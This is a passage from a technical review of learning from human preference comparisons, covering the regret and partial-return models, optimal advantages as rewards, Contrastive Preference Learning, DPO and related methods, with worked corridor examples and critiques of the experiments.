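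Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose $Q$-estimates start at the potential. Using $A^*$ as the reward in the corridor is therefore like using the true reward with $Q$-estimates that start at $V^*$, so the agent only has to learn which actions have values below $V^*$.

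A designer who knows that $g$ is $A^*$ can skip even this step. Since the sweep only copies the advantages into a table, the agent can instead choose the action with the highest $g$ in each state. Knox and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning step wastes computation and interaction with the environment, and that the agent also behaves badly while it learns. They note, however, that picking the best action can be hard when there are very many, as when an action is an entire written answer. Some search is then necessary, and reinforcement learning is one way to do it. Contrastive preference learning avoids the search by fitting a policy, instead of $A^*$, to the comparisons.

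### A loop that costs nothing

Policy invariance can fail without discounting, as a task with a single state shows. The agent can stay for a reward of 0, or leave for a reward of 1, which ends the task. The best possible total reward is 1, and the agent can still get it after staying for one step by leaving on the next. Both actions therefore have a $Q^*$ of 1 and an advantage of 0.

With $A^*$ as the reward, every policy in this task collects 0, so every policy is optimal, including one that stays forever. Under the true reward, staying forever earns 0, while leaving earns 1. Acting greedily on $A^*$ doesn't help, because the two actions are tied. The problem only affects policies that might never leave. An agent that leaves with a probability of 1% at each step will eventually leave and earn the reward of 1.

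The zero-maximum theorem still holds here, but the step from $A^*$ back to the true reward fails. In their proof, Knox and colleagues take it as true by definition that a policy is optimal if it always takes an action with the highest $Q^*$. Without discounting, this can be false, because an agent that stays forever loses the full point of reward even though no single decision to stay loses anything.

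The same gap appears in the sum of shaping bonuses. The state has an optimal value of 1, so shaping with $V^*$ lowers the total of an agent that leaves from 1 to 0. An agent that stays forever never reaches the absorbing state, so nothing is deducted and its total stays at 0, the same as that of the agent that leaves.

Ng, Harada and Russell's conditions exclude this case because they require every policy in an undiscounted task to reach the absorbing state with probability 1. Knox and colleagues assume only that their tasks are undiscounted and have terminal states, which doesn't guarantee that every policy reaches one.

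Ng and colleagues' condition is stricter than necessary. It also rules out the corridor, where an agent could bump into the wall forever. Policy invariance still holds there because each bump loses the agent a point and has an advantage of −1.

A weaker condition comes from research on stochastic shortest paths, which are tasks of reaching a goal at the lowest expected cost. *Stochasticity Is Not the Hard Part* (2026) gives the standard version, in which acting greedily on the optimal values is optimal if at least one policy is sure to reach the goal eventually, and every policy that isn't sure to reach it has an infinite expected cost from at least one state. The corridor meets this condition, but the task with one state does not, because staying forever has zero cost.

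In *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments*, Francis-Staite (2022) calls such a loop a zero-cycle. She usually prevents it by assuming a positive minimum cost per step, and notes that researchers can otherwise add a tiny cost to every step that has zero cost. If staying had a cost of 0.01, its advantage would be −0.01 and the tie would disappear.

Any discount factor below 1 has the same effect. Staying for one step delays the point, so its advantage is $\gamma - 1$, which is negative. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, staying is worth 0.99 and its advantage is −0.01. But the advantages themselves have to be calculated with discounting. If the person who judges the segments doesn't discount, both advantages are 0, and a discount factor that the designer adds during training leaves them at 0.

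Loops with zero total reward can also occur in the gridworlds that Knox and colleagues used for their experiments. Each step gives a reward of -1, and entering a cell with a coin adds 1. The state includes only the agent's location, so the coins never run out, and an agent can move back and forth between two neighbouring coins forever with a total reward of zero. The experimenters used a discount factor of 0.999 when computing optimal values, to keep the calculation from running forever. This discount makes stepping between the coins slightly worse than heading for a goal with a positive reward.

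### Learning speed in gridworlds

Knox and colleagues tested whether the advantage function speeds up learning on 100 randomly generated gridworlds, ranging from 5 by 3 to 10 by 15 cells. Each had one cell that ended the task successfully, with a reward between 0 and 50. Some also had cells that ended it in failure, with a penalty between 5 and 50, and cells with coins or obstacles.

A program supplied the comparisons and always picked the segment with the lower regret. The experimenters used 100,000 comparisons to fit an estimate of $A^*$. They then ran Q-learning with the true reward, the exact $A^*$ and the estimated $A^*$, for 1,600 episodes of at most 1,000 steps each. To compare results across gridworlds, they rescaled the true return so that a random policy scored 0 and the best policy scored 1.

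They measured the area between each learning curve and the perfect score of 1, so a smaller area means faster learning. The area was largest for the true reward, smaller for the estimated advantages and smallest for the exact ones, and each difference was significant (p < 0.00003). The version they published in 2024 added an agent that acted greedily on the estimated advantages with no Q-learning. It did better than all three, which supports their claim that the Q-learning step is wasteful.

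The results are in the order the theory predicts, but the set-up may have exaggerated the gap between the true reward and the advantages. Knox and colleagues tuned the settings of Q-learning on 10 of the estimated advantage functions and describe no separate tuning for the true reward. Settings that suit a reward that is informative at every step may not suit one where the agent has to learn from distant outcomes.

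The estimate also used a lot of data. The largest gridworld has 150 cells and four actions, so the program learned at most 600 numbers from 100,000 comparisons. At the speed of Christiano and colleagues' Atari raters, one person would need about 100 hours to make that many comparisons. Even with this much data, the estimate was not exact, and the theorem no longer guarantees the right policy when the highest estimate in a state isn't 0. In a talk on the paper, Knox and colleagues said designers should not use the estimate as a reward, although it was "not as bad as we would have expected".

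## The view that the policy should be learned directly

An agent that acts greedily on $g$ needs no reward, but the designer still has to fit $g$ and the agent still has to search for the best action. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL) removes $g$ as well by fitting a policy directly to the comparisons. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, including Knox, posted the paper in October 2023 and published it at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024.

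Hejna and colleagues accept the regret model but object to how people had used it. Researchers had tried Knox and colleagues' computationally demanding 2022 method only on small grids, and ordinary RLHF ends with a reinforcement learning stage, which is often unstable. Hejna and colleagues argue that the regret model makes this stage unnecessary, because people who judge by regret already report how close each segment came to the best policy.

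### Paying the agent to stay random

To turn advantages into a policy, Hejna and colleagues change what the agent is trying to do. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent collects the reward plus a bonus for unpredictable choices:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The logarithm of a probability is negative or zero, so the term $-\alpha \log \pi$ adds a bonus to the total, which is larger for less likely actions. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two actions gets a bonus of $0.69\alpha$ per step, while one that always takes the same action gets none. The temperature $\alpha$ sets how much reward the agent will give up to act more randomly.

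Without the bonus, a policy contains less information than the advantages, because the size of a mistake has no effect on which policy is best. Adding the bonus makes an agent in the corridor sometimes step left, and how often it does so depends on how much worse that step is.

The exact relation takes a few lines to derive. Let $Q^*_\alpha(s,a)$ be the expected total from taking $a$ in $s$ and behaving optimally afterwards, counting future bonuses. For a single state, define

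$$V^*_\alpha(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a e^{Q^*_\alpha(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*_\alpha(s,a) - V^*_\alpha(s))/\alpha}$$

The probabilities $\pi^*$ add up to 1 because of the way we defined $V^*_\alpha$. An agent that chooses with some other probabilities $\pi$ in this state expects

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big[Q^*_\alpha(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)\big] = V^*_\alpha(s) - \alpha \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi^*(a \mid s)}$$

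The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so the agent does best with $\pi = \pi^*$ and then expects $V^*_\alpha(s)$. The advantage under this objective is therefore

$$A^*_\alpha(s,a) = Q^*_\alpha(s,a) - V^*_\alpha(s) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

Hejna and colleagues take this relation from Ziebart's 2010 work on maximum causal entropy. It means that anyone who has either the best policy or the advantages also has the other.

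The ordinary advantage $A^*$ has a maximum of 0 in each state. The new one instead has exponentials, $e^{A^*_\alpha/\alpha}$, that sum to 1 in each state. Here are both for the corridor, with $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting:

| Cell | $A^*$ of left | $A^*$ of right | $A^*_\alpha$ of left | $A^*_\alpha$ of right | $\pi^*$ of left | $\pi^*$ of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.46 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
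| 2 | −2 | 0 | −1.54 | −0.24 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | −1.76 | −0.19 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Even the right move now has a negative advantage, because an agent certain to make it would earn no bonus in that cell. Stepping left from cell 2 reduces the return by less than 2, because the agent collects bonuses during the extra steps. As $\alpha$ shrinks, these differences vanish, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ the two versions of the advantage agree to three decimal places.

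### The loss

Hejna and colleagues take the regret model, replace each advantage with $\alpha \log \pi$ and weight step $t$ of a segment by $\gamma^t$. The score of a segment becomes

$$S_\pi(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

and the loss, summed over pairs in which a person preferred $\sigma^+$ to $\sigma^-$, is

$$\text{loss}_{\text{CPL}}(\pi) = -\sum_{(\sigma^+,\sigma^-)} \log \frac{e^{S_\pi(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S_\pi(\sigma^+)} + e^{S_\pi(\sigma^-)}}$$

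This is the usual cross-entropy loss with log-probabilities in place of the scores, so we only need to fit the policy.

With $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, the formula compares the products of the action probabilities in the two segments, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. In the states concerned, the best policy takes the two actions of 1→2→3 with probability 0.63 × 0.79, or about 0.50, and those of 3→2→1 with probability 0.17 × 0.21, or about 0.04. The predicted chance that the rater prefers the first segment is therefore 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.04), or about 0.93, compared with 0.98 under the ordinary regret model. Minimising the loss makes the actions in preferred segments more likely than those in rejected ones, by a margin that matches how often people agree.

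The computation doesn't require predicting what happens after an action, estimating a value function, or having the agent act in the environment. The clips can therefore come from any source, including agents much worse than the one the designer wants.

### Why the policy and not the advantages

Hejna and colleagues object to the seemingly simpler method of fitting the advantages with an unconstrained neural network and then turning them into a policy. They call this the naïve approach and argue that the network may learn something that is not an advantage function.

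Suppose the network gives left and right in cell 2 the scores −1 and 0.5, with $\alpha = 1$. The exponentials are 0.37 and 1.65, which sum to 2.02. The exponentials of a real $A^*_\alpha$ sum to 1 whatever the reward, so no reward function has these two scores as its optimal advantages. Subtracting 0.70 from both scores would bring the sum back to 1, but it would also change the total of every segment that passes through cell 2. The corrected scores would then fit the comparisons less well than the originals, so the constraint has to hold during fitting.

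With two actions, it is easy to make the sum equal 1, and a programmer who does so has written down a policy. For a robot arm with continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral over every possible movement, which nobody can compute for an arbitrary network at every training step. A policy network has the constraint built in. A common design outputs the centre of a bell curve over movements, which integrates to 1 wherever its centre is.

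The constraint also removes the arbitrary constant, which Christiano and colleagues had to remove by normalising. Adding 0.5 to both log-probabilities in cell 2 would turn 0.21 and 0.79 into 0.35 and 1.30, which do not sum to 1.

Hejna and colleagues state the benefit as a proposition: CPL learns a consistent advantage function, meaning one that is the optimal advantage for some reward. To prove it, take any policy $\hat\pi$ and use $\alpha \log \hat\pi$ as the reward. Reward and bonus together then come, in each state, to

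$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big[\alpha \log \hat\pi(a \mid s) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

which is $-\alpha$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\hat\pi$. No policy can make it positive, and $\hat\pi$ makes it zero everywhere. So $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for this reward, every state has an optimal value of 0, and $\alpha \log \hat\pi$ is the optimal advantage. The same argument carries policy invariance over to maximum-entropy learning. An agent that uses $A^*_\alpha$ as its reward ends up with the policy that was best for the original reward.

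The proposition is weaker than it may seem. The proof works for any policy that gives every action some probability, including one that walks left in the corridor nine times out of ten. That policy is optimal for a reward of $\log 0.9$ for left and $\log 0.1$ for right. Consistency rules out malformed advantage functions, but it doesn't bring the learned one any closer to what the rater wants. Hejna and colleagues add that more comparisons can only improve the estimate of the rater's reward, but that doesn't follow from the proposition, and a batch of unlucky or careless answers could make the estimate worse.

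### What unlimited comparisons would settle

A separate theorem shows that CPL recovers the best policy for the rater's hidden reward if the raters follow the regret model and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

The error is $D(s,a) = \alpha \log \hat\pi(a \mid s) - A^*_\alpha(s,a)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the fitted policy. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the real rates of choice, which requires the weighted sum of $D$ to be the same for every segment. Two segments that are identical up to the last action can have equal sums only if $D$ is the same for both last actions. So in any state where a segment can end, the fitted advantages differ from the true ones by the same amount for every action. That amount must be zero, because the exponentials of the advantages divided by $\alpha$ sum to 1 over actions for both the fitted and the true advantages.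 Once the error at the last step is zero, the same reasoning applies to the step before it, and so on back to the first.

Hejna and colleagues' printed proof differs slightly in that it shortens the segments one step at a time by summing the exponentials over the last action. That step is exact only without discounting, because the exponentials of advantages multiplied by $\gamma^t$ needn't sum to 1. The version above works for any discount factor greater than zero, so the theorem still holds.

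In the corridor, comparing one pair of paths is enough to recover the policy in cell 2. A rater compares 1→2→3 with 1→2→1, which share their first step, and prefers the first 79% of the time. The odds are about 3.7 to 1, so right must be about 3.7 times as likely as left in cell 2. Since the two probabilities sum to 1, they must be 0.79 and 0.21, as in the table.

Most such theorems assume unlimited data, but the assumptions about the rater are more particular to CPL. One is that the designer knows the rater's discount factor, which Hejna and colleagues list as a limitation because it would be hard for a person to communicate. The discount factor stopped mattering in the previous section once $A^*$ served as the reward, but it matters here because it sets the weight of each step in a clip. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the last step of a 64-step clip counts 0.53 times as much as the first, so a blunder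 at the end lowers the clip's score about half as much as the same blunder at the start. A rater who minds both equally would violate the assumption. Hejna and colleagues suggest learning $\gamma$ from the comparisons, but they leave this to future work.

The assumption that people's regret includes the bonus for randomness is harder to defend. Suppose a rater compares two clips of one step each. In the first, ten actions are equally good and the agent takes one of them. In the second, only one action is good and the agent takes it. The agent makes no mistake in either clip, so ordinary regret is 0 for both and the rater should be indifferent. Under the entropy-regularised model, the first step has an advantage of $-\alpha \log 10$, and with $\alpha = 1$ the model predicts that the rater prefers the second clip 91% of the time. A person has no obvious reason to prefer it. With $\alpha = 0.1$,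 the prediction falls to about 56%.

The comparisons that Knox and colleagues collected from people in 2022 supported regret in its ordinary form, so they aren't evidence for the maximum-entropy form assumed here. In most of Hejna and colleagues' experiments, a program made the comparisons. It estimated regret from an agent that they had trained with soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy algorithm, so the comparisons met the assumption by construction.

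### What a limited set leaves open

With a limited number of comparisons, many policies can fit equally well. Hejna and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has one state and three actions, in which the rater only compares actions 1 and 2. Suppose the rater prefers each of them half the time. The loss is lowest when the policy makes the two equally likely, and it doesn't depend on action 3. A policy with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) therefore has the same loss, 0.69 per comparison, as one with (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which takes action 3 80% of the time even though the rater has never seen it.

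If the rater always prefers action 1, the loss keeps falling as the probability of action 2 approaches zero, so the implied advantage of action 2 goes to minus infinity. The fit still does not determine the probability of action 3, since (0.2, 0, 0.8) fits as well as (1, 0, 0).

The same happens in larger tasks. Each comparison constrains only the difference between two segment totals, so changing the log-probabilities without changing those differences doesn't affect the loss. The probabilities can still sum to 1 if an action that appears in no segment absorbs the surplus or shortfall. The loss is convex in the log-probabilities, so every local minimum is a global minimum, but it isn't strictly convex, so it can have many equally good minima.

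Labelling more pairs of the same clips helps less than it appears to. One of Hejna and colleagues' datasets has 2,500 clips of 64 steps, with every pair labelled, for about 3.1 million comparisons. These comparisons depend only on the 2,500 segment totals, so they can fix at most 2,499 independent differences, while the clips contain 160,000 steps. A neural network fills in the rest by treating similar states alike, but the loss doesn't specify how it should treat actions unlike any in the data.

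Hejna and colleagues' remedy is to count the rejected segment for less. They multiply its score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{CPL}(\lambda)}(\pi) = -\sum_{(\sigma^+,\sigma^-)} \log \frac{e^{S_\pi(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S_\pi(\sigma^+)} + e^{\lambda S_\pi(\sigma^-)}}$$

Raising the log-probabilities of both segments by the same amount leaves the original loss unchanged but lowers the modified loss, because the preferred segment's score rises by the full amount and the rejected segment's by only a fraction $\lambda$ of it. The modified loss therefore favors policies that keep their probability on actions that appear in the segments, even rejected ones.

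In the three-action example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a loss of 0.88 per comparison and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) has a loss of 1.43. Hejna and colleagues prove more generally that if two comparisons have the same ordinary loss, the one whose segments are more likely under the policy has the lower regularised loss.

This correction introduces a bias. If a rater compares single steps left and right in cell 2 without limit, the ordinary loss recovers the true probability of 0.79 for right, while the loss with $\lambda = 0.5$ is lowest at about 0.81. The convergence theorem covers the loss without $\lambda$. A small distortion among recorded movements is probably worth accepting for a robot that may otherwise try movements nobody has recorded. Hejna and colleagues also tried a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour and a version with a reference policy,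 and found that $\lambda$ worked best in their experiments.

### The direct methods that came before

They adapted $\lambda$ from work that had nothing to do with regret, and whose first version didn't involve human preferences either. In January 2023, An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Designing an Offline Reinforcement Learning Objective from Scratch*, looked for a way to score a policy from recorded trajectories whose returns they knew. They wanted a good policy to be closer to a high-return trajectory than to a low-return one, and not to stray far from the recordings altogether. Writing $d_i$ for the average distance between the policy's actions and those in the better trajectory, and $d_j$ for the distance to the worse one, they scored each pair as

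$$\log \frac{e^{-d_i}}{e^{-d_i} + e^{-\lambda d_j}}$$

which is roughly $-\max(0, d_i - \lambda d_j)$. With $\lambda = 1$, a policy at distances 1 and 3 scores about the same as one at distances 11 and 13. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the distant policy pays a penalty of 4.5 and the near one still pays almost nothing.

If we replace the negative distance with a segment's summed log-probability, this becomes the CPL loss with $\lambda$. An and colleagues took the form from contrastive learning, which trains a network to score a matching example (the positive) above a non-matching one (the negative). In image recognition, the positive might be an altered copy of a picture and the negative a different picture. In CPL, the positive is the preferred segment and the negative is the rejected one, hence the name. If people rank several segments instead of comparing two, the derivation leads to InfoNCE,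 a standard contrastive loss, with all the segments ranked below the positive as negatives.

Two groups reached nearly the same formula, one from a theory of how people judge and the other from two rules about what a good policy should look like. Good results from training with this loss would therefore be only weak evidence for the regret model.

In October 2023, An and colleagues revised their paper into *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), which replaced known returns with human preferences. They dropped the reward model because an accurate one is hard to obtain from preferences alone, particularly human ones. Hejna and colleagues cite the October version, so the method preceded theirs, though the paper's first version, from January, did not use human raters.

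Two other direct methods had come out in May. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted to spare language-model developers the reinforcement learning stage, which they describe as complex and often unstable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) assumes that a person compares the hidden rewards of two whole answers to a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues rewrite the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ in terms of the best policy that stays near a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

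$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$\beta$ plays the role of $\alpha$, and $Z(x)$ is a normalising sum over every possible answer, which is impractical to compute. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. The substitution closely resembles CPL's, but the argument doesn't use advantages or regret. Hejna and colleagues later showed that DPO is the special case of CPL in which segments are one step long and start in the same state.

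In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) work on simulated robots and object that the usual method uses too many networks. It can involve a reward function, a policy and up to two estimates of $Q$, and errors in the reward pass into the others. They keep $Q$ and drop the reward, because for a fixed policy each determines the other. The reward of a step is $Q(s,a)$ minus the discounted value of the next state. In the corridor, stepping left from cell 2 has a $Q^*$ of −4 and leads to a state with value −3, so the implied reward is −1, which is correct. They then fit $Q$ so that the implied rewards match people's choices, still assuming that people judge by partial return.

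This method removes the reward model but still needs reinforcement learning, since $Q$ and the policy have to improve in turns. The arbitrary constant also causes a problem. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change the predicted choices, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ it adds 100 to every $Q$-value. When an algorithm improves $Q$ step by step, its targets could keep rising, so Hejna and Sadigh add a penalty on large implied rewards to hold them near zero. CPL doesn't need this penalty because the probabilities already fix the constant.

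The advantage reading therefore contributed a reason to fit policies to segments of many steps that start in different states, not the idea of direct learning itself. DPO's cancellation doesn't work for such segments because each starting state has its own normalising term. Hejna and Sadigh wrote CPL with Rafailov and Finn, who had worked on DPO, and with Knox and Niekum, who had proposed the advantage reading. The paper's note on contributions credits Rafailov with suggesting the link between advantages and likelihoods.

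Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) combine CPL with DPO's reference model in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*. They write the advantage as $\alpha \log (\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so an action has a positive advantage if the best policy takes it more often than the reference policy does. Their stated reasons for starting from CPL are its regret model and the difficulty of reinforcement learning. They also label each segment in the comparisons as safe or unsafe. Their safety loss pushes the scores of safe segments above a running average and those of unsafe segments below it, and they fit the policy to the comparisons subject to a limit on this loss. The usual approach is to learn a reward and a separate cost function and then run reinforcement learning under a constraint, whereas Gong and colleagues learn neither function.

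## The view that people do not judge by the optimal policy

Both CPL and the claim that $g$ estimates $A^*$ depend on the premise that people compare segments by optimal advantage. Several researchers accept the criticism of partial return but doubt this premise. They think a rater judges a segment by what its agent is likely to do next, or by what the rater believes the agent can do, and that few raters have the best possible policy in mind.

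### The evidence for regret

The premise rests largely on comparisons that Knox and colleagues collected in 2022 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants watched a delivery van drive around a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ended the episode. Every other move lost 1 point on white road and 2 on brick, while a coin added a point and a roadblock took one away. The experimenters described these rewards as sums of money and let participants drive the van, first on practice maps and then on the map in the study. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of driving segments. The experimenters dropped people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

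The experimenters first measured how well each preference model predicted people's choices, using the loss on held-out comparisons. Each model had one adjustable number, the scale of the rewards. The regret model had a loss of 0.57, the partial return model 0.62 and a coin toss 0.69. On average, the regret model gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the partial return model and 50% for a coin toss. The regret model therefore predicts people better, but it leaves much of their behaviour unexplained. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because a pair that a participant marked as equal has a loss of at least 0.69 under any model.

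The second test used pairs of segments whose partial returns differed by the same amount, so the partial return model makes the same prediction for all of them. Choices still varied with the segments' gains in $V^*$, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 in the two groups of pairs large enough to test (p < 0.0001).

Finally, Knox and colleagues learned a reward under each model from the human comparisons, computed the best policy for it and scored that policy by the true reward. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to a nearly optimal policy. With about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often than the partial return model. The experimenters had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial return model's results, and without that batch its policies were worse than random driving.

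These results are strong evidence against partial return but weaker evidence that people judge by the optimal policy. The correlation shows that people care whether the van's prospects improved, but a rater who valued each cell by how an ordinary driver would do from there would also prefer segments that bring the van closer to its destination. The participants were also unusually well informed, since they knew the rewards and had driven on the map. However, the experimenters designed the task so that the best route was hard to work out from most cells, and regret still fitted better.

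Knox and colleagues anticipated some of the objections and did not claim that everyone judges by regret. They wrote that the regret model assumes people can tell optimal segments from suboptimal ones, which is less true when the rater has less expertise. They also suspected that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge.

### Teaching people a preference model

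Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether people can be led to choose by partial return or by regret without changing what they want. In one experiment, participants saw the regret or the partial return of each segment while they chose. A designer who could calculate these numbers would already have the reward function, so this experiment only shows what is possible. In another, participants learned to choose by one of these measures before they started. In a third, the experimenters changed only the question that participants answered.

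People conformed closely to either model when they saw the numbers or had training. Changing the question also moved them towards either model, but the effect was significant only for particular models in particular settings. In a follow-up where participants had to apply their training to a new task, they did not conform to one of the models at all. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that applying the training may have been too tiring.

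If instructions can change how people judge, then whether $g$ estimates $r$ or $A^*$ depends partly on the designer's interface. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as an opportunity. Even a designer who knows exactly how people choose might want them to choose differently, because another preference model may need less data or allow a simpler algorithm. They also cite findings that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will shape a learning system, so annotators may already be thinking about the agent that will learn from them.

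### Judging the agent that produced the segment

For Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, the mistake is to treat optimal advantage and regret as the same thing. Regret in the usual sense is the gap between what the best policy would have earned and what the actual policy earned. The optimal advantage leaves out everything the agent would do badly after the action. Cho and colleagues therefore replace the $Q^*$ in the optimal advantage with $Q^\pi$, the expected return from taking the action and then following $\pi$, the policy that produced the segment:

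$$\text{negative behaviour regret} = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The name "behaviour regret" keeps this quantity apart from the regret of Knox and colleagues.

The two can rank segments in opposite orders. Suppose one agent in the corridor chooses each move by tossing a coin, while another steps right 90% of the time. In cell 2, the coin-tosser happens to step right and the other agent happens to step left. The coin-tosser, now in cell 3, still needs six steps on average to reach the goal, while the other agent, now in cell 1, needs about 3.6.

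| Segment | $Q^*$ | $Q^* - V^*$ | $Q^\pi$ | $Q^\pi - V^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tosser steps right from cell 2 | −2 | 0 | −7 | −5 |
| Careful agent steps left from cell 2 | −4 | −2 | −4.6 | −2.6 |

A rater who judges by optimal advantage prefers the coin-tosser's step 88% of the time, while one who judges by behaviour regret prefers it only 8%, because the coin-tosser will probably waste its good move.

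Behaviour regret looks less natural as an account of human judgement when segments are longer. If the coin-tosser happens to walk 1→2→3, its two steps score −8 and −5, totalling −13, although it made no mistake. The mistakes it is likely to make after cell 3 count twice, once in each step's $Q^\pi$.

Cho and colleagues aim to solve a problem they call likelihood mismatch. In their example, a weak agent scores 10 by going through one state, which makes that state look better than another. The best agent scores 20 by going through the other state, so its segments make that state look better. A learner can attribute this contradiction to the weak agent's mistakes if it knows which agent produced each segment. If it treats all the segments as the best agent's, it has to attribute the contradiction to chance in the environment and may conclude that the wrong state is better.

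The optimal advantage of an action is the same whichever agent takes it, so this contradiction arises for CPL only if raters judge a segment worse because of what its agent would do later. Cho and colleagues present no human data showing that raters do this.

To train a policy on behaviour regret, they use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, as CPL does. Choosing by $\pi$ instead of the best policy $\pi^*$ in a single state costs $\alpha$ times the KL divergence between them. Adding up this cost over all the later states that $\pi$ is expected to visit, with discounting, gives $Q^* - Q^\pi$, so that

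$$Q^\pi(s,a) - V^*(s) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s) - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{l>0} \gamma^l\, \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_l)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s_l)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the CPL score. The second lowers a step's score if the agent that took the step later behaves unlike the best policy. The loss is again the cross-entropy, with the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$. Computing the second term exactly would require running the original agent from every recorded step, so the algorithm uses only the next few steps of the recorded segment. With zero steps of lookahead, it reduces to CPL. When the original agent's policy was not recorded, Cho and colleagues assume one that always takes the recorded actions.

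The experiments covered six simulated robot-arm tasks, each with four sets of comparisons. Some sets contained segments from a single policy and others a mixture from policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time. The method had a higher success rate than CPL in 22 of the 24 cases. The largest gap was in picking an object from a bin, where the method succeeded 84% of the time and CPL 18% in one of the mixed sets. Compared with a method that learns a reward first, it did better in only 14 of the 24 cases and did worse every time at opening a door, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that it "consistently outperforms" the other methods, though it used only about 6% as many parameters. Replacing the true policy labels with assumed ones lowered performance a little when all the segments came from one policy and a lot when they came from several, which is the best evidence that the labels help.

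A program made the comparisons in these experiments by computing regret from the value estimates of an agent that always succeeded. The labels therefore appear to follow the optimal advantage, as in the CPL experiments, and the results don't show that the new method describes raters better.

### Judging by what the agent will do next

A rater who judges by regret has to know how well the best policy would do, and so how the environment responds to actions that the segment doesn't show. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, argue that this is too much to ask in complicated environments. They propose a preference model between partial return and regret, in which the rater adds up the rewards in the segment and then guesses how the agent on screen will do from there. For a segment of $L$ steps, the score is

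$$S(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\big(Q^\pi(s_L,a_L) + \xi\big)$$

and the probability of preferring the first segment is $\text{logistic}(S(\sigma_1) - S(\sigma_2))$. Here $\pi$ is the policy that produced the segments and $\xi$ is the rater's error in guessing its future, which may be as large as $\nu$ in either direction.

If the agent in the corridor usually acts well, this model gives 1→2→3 a score of −1 − 2 = −3 and 3→2→1 a score of −1 − 4 = −5, without discounting or error. It predicts that a rater prefers the first segment 88% of the time. The formula has no term for where a segment starts, so 3→2→3 also scores −3, even though the agent wasted two steps. The model therefore predicts that a rater is indifferent between 3→2→3 and 1→2→3, while regret predicts that the rater prefers 1→2→3 88% of the time. Leaving out the start is a bigger problem for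 describing people than for training the policy, because a term that depends only on the starting state doesn't change the average direction of a policy update.

SP3O stands for segment pairwise proximal policy optimization. It trains a policy without learning a reward or a value function, in repeated rounds:

1. The current agent acts in the environment, and the algorithm cuts the results into segments and pairs them at random.
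2. Raters compare each pair several times, and the algorithm inverts the logistic function to turn their votes into a difference in score. If 44 of 50 votes go to one segment, the difference is about 2.
3. The algorithm makes the actions in the higher-scoring segment more likely, in proportion to the difference, and limits how far one round can move the policy.

Assmus and colleagues prove that this update points in the same direction on average as ordinary reinforcement learning on the full task, if the policy being updated produced the segments and raters guess its future correctly. They also show that longer segments reduce the effect of errors in those guesses but make the estimate noisier, because raters can compare fewer of them in the same viewing time. The error is multiplied by $\gamma^{L-1}$ for segments of $L$ steps, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ about 96% of it remains at 5 steps and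 61% at 50.

In three simulated robot tasks, Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three methods that learn from whole trajectories. At the longest time horizon, SP3O beat all of them with at least one of three segment lengths, though choosing the best length afterwards biases the comparison in its favor. A program supplied the preferences from the true rewards, and used the actual rest of each run as its guess of the future. The method also needs far more votes than people could give. At a horizon of 1,000 steps with segments of 20, each update needs 2,250 pairs and 50 votes on each, or about 11 million votes over the 100 updates. They concede that the method only suits settings where feedback is easy to obtain, for example from another AI system.

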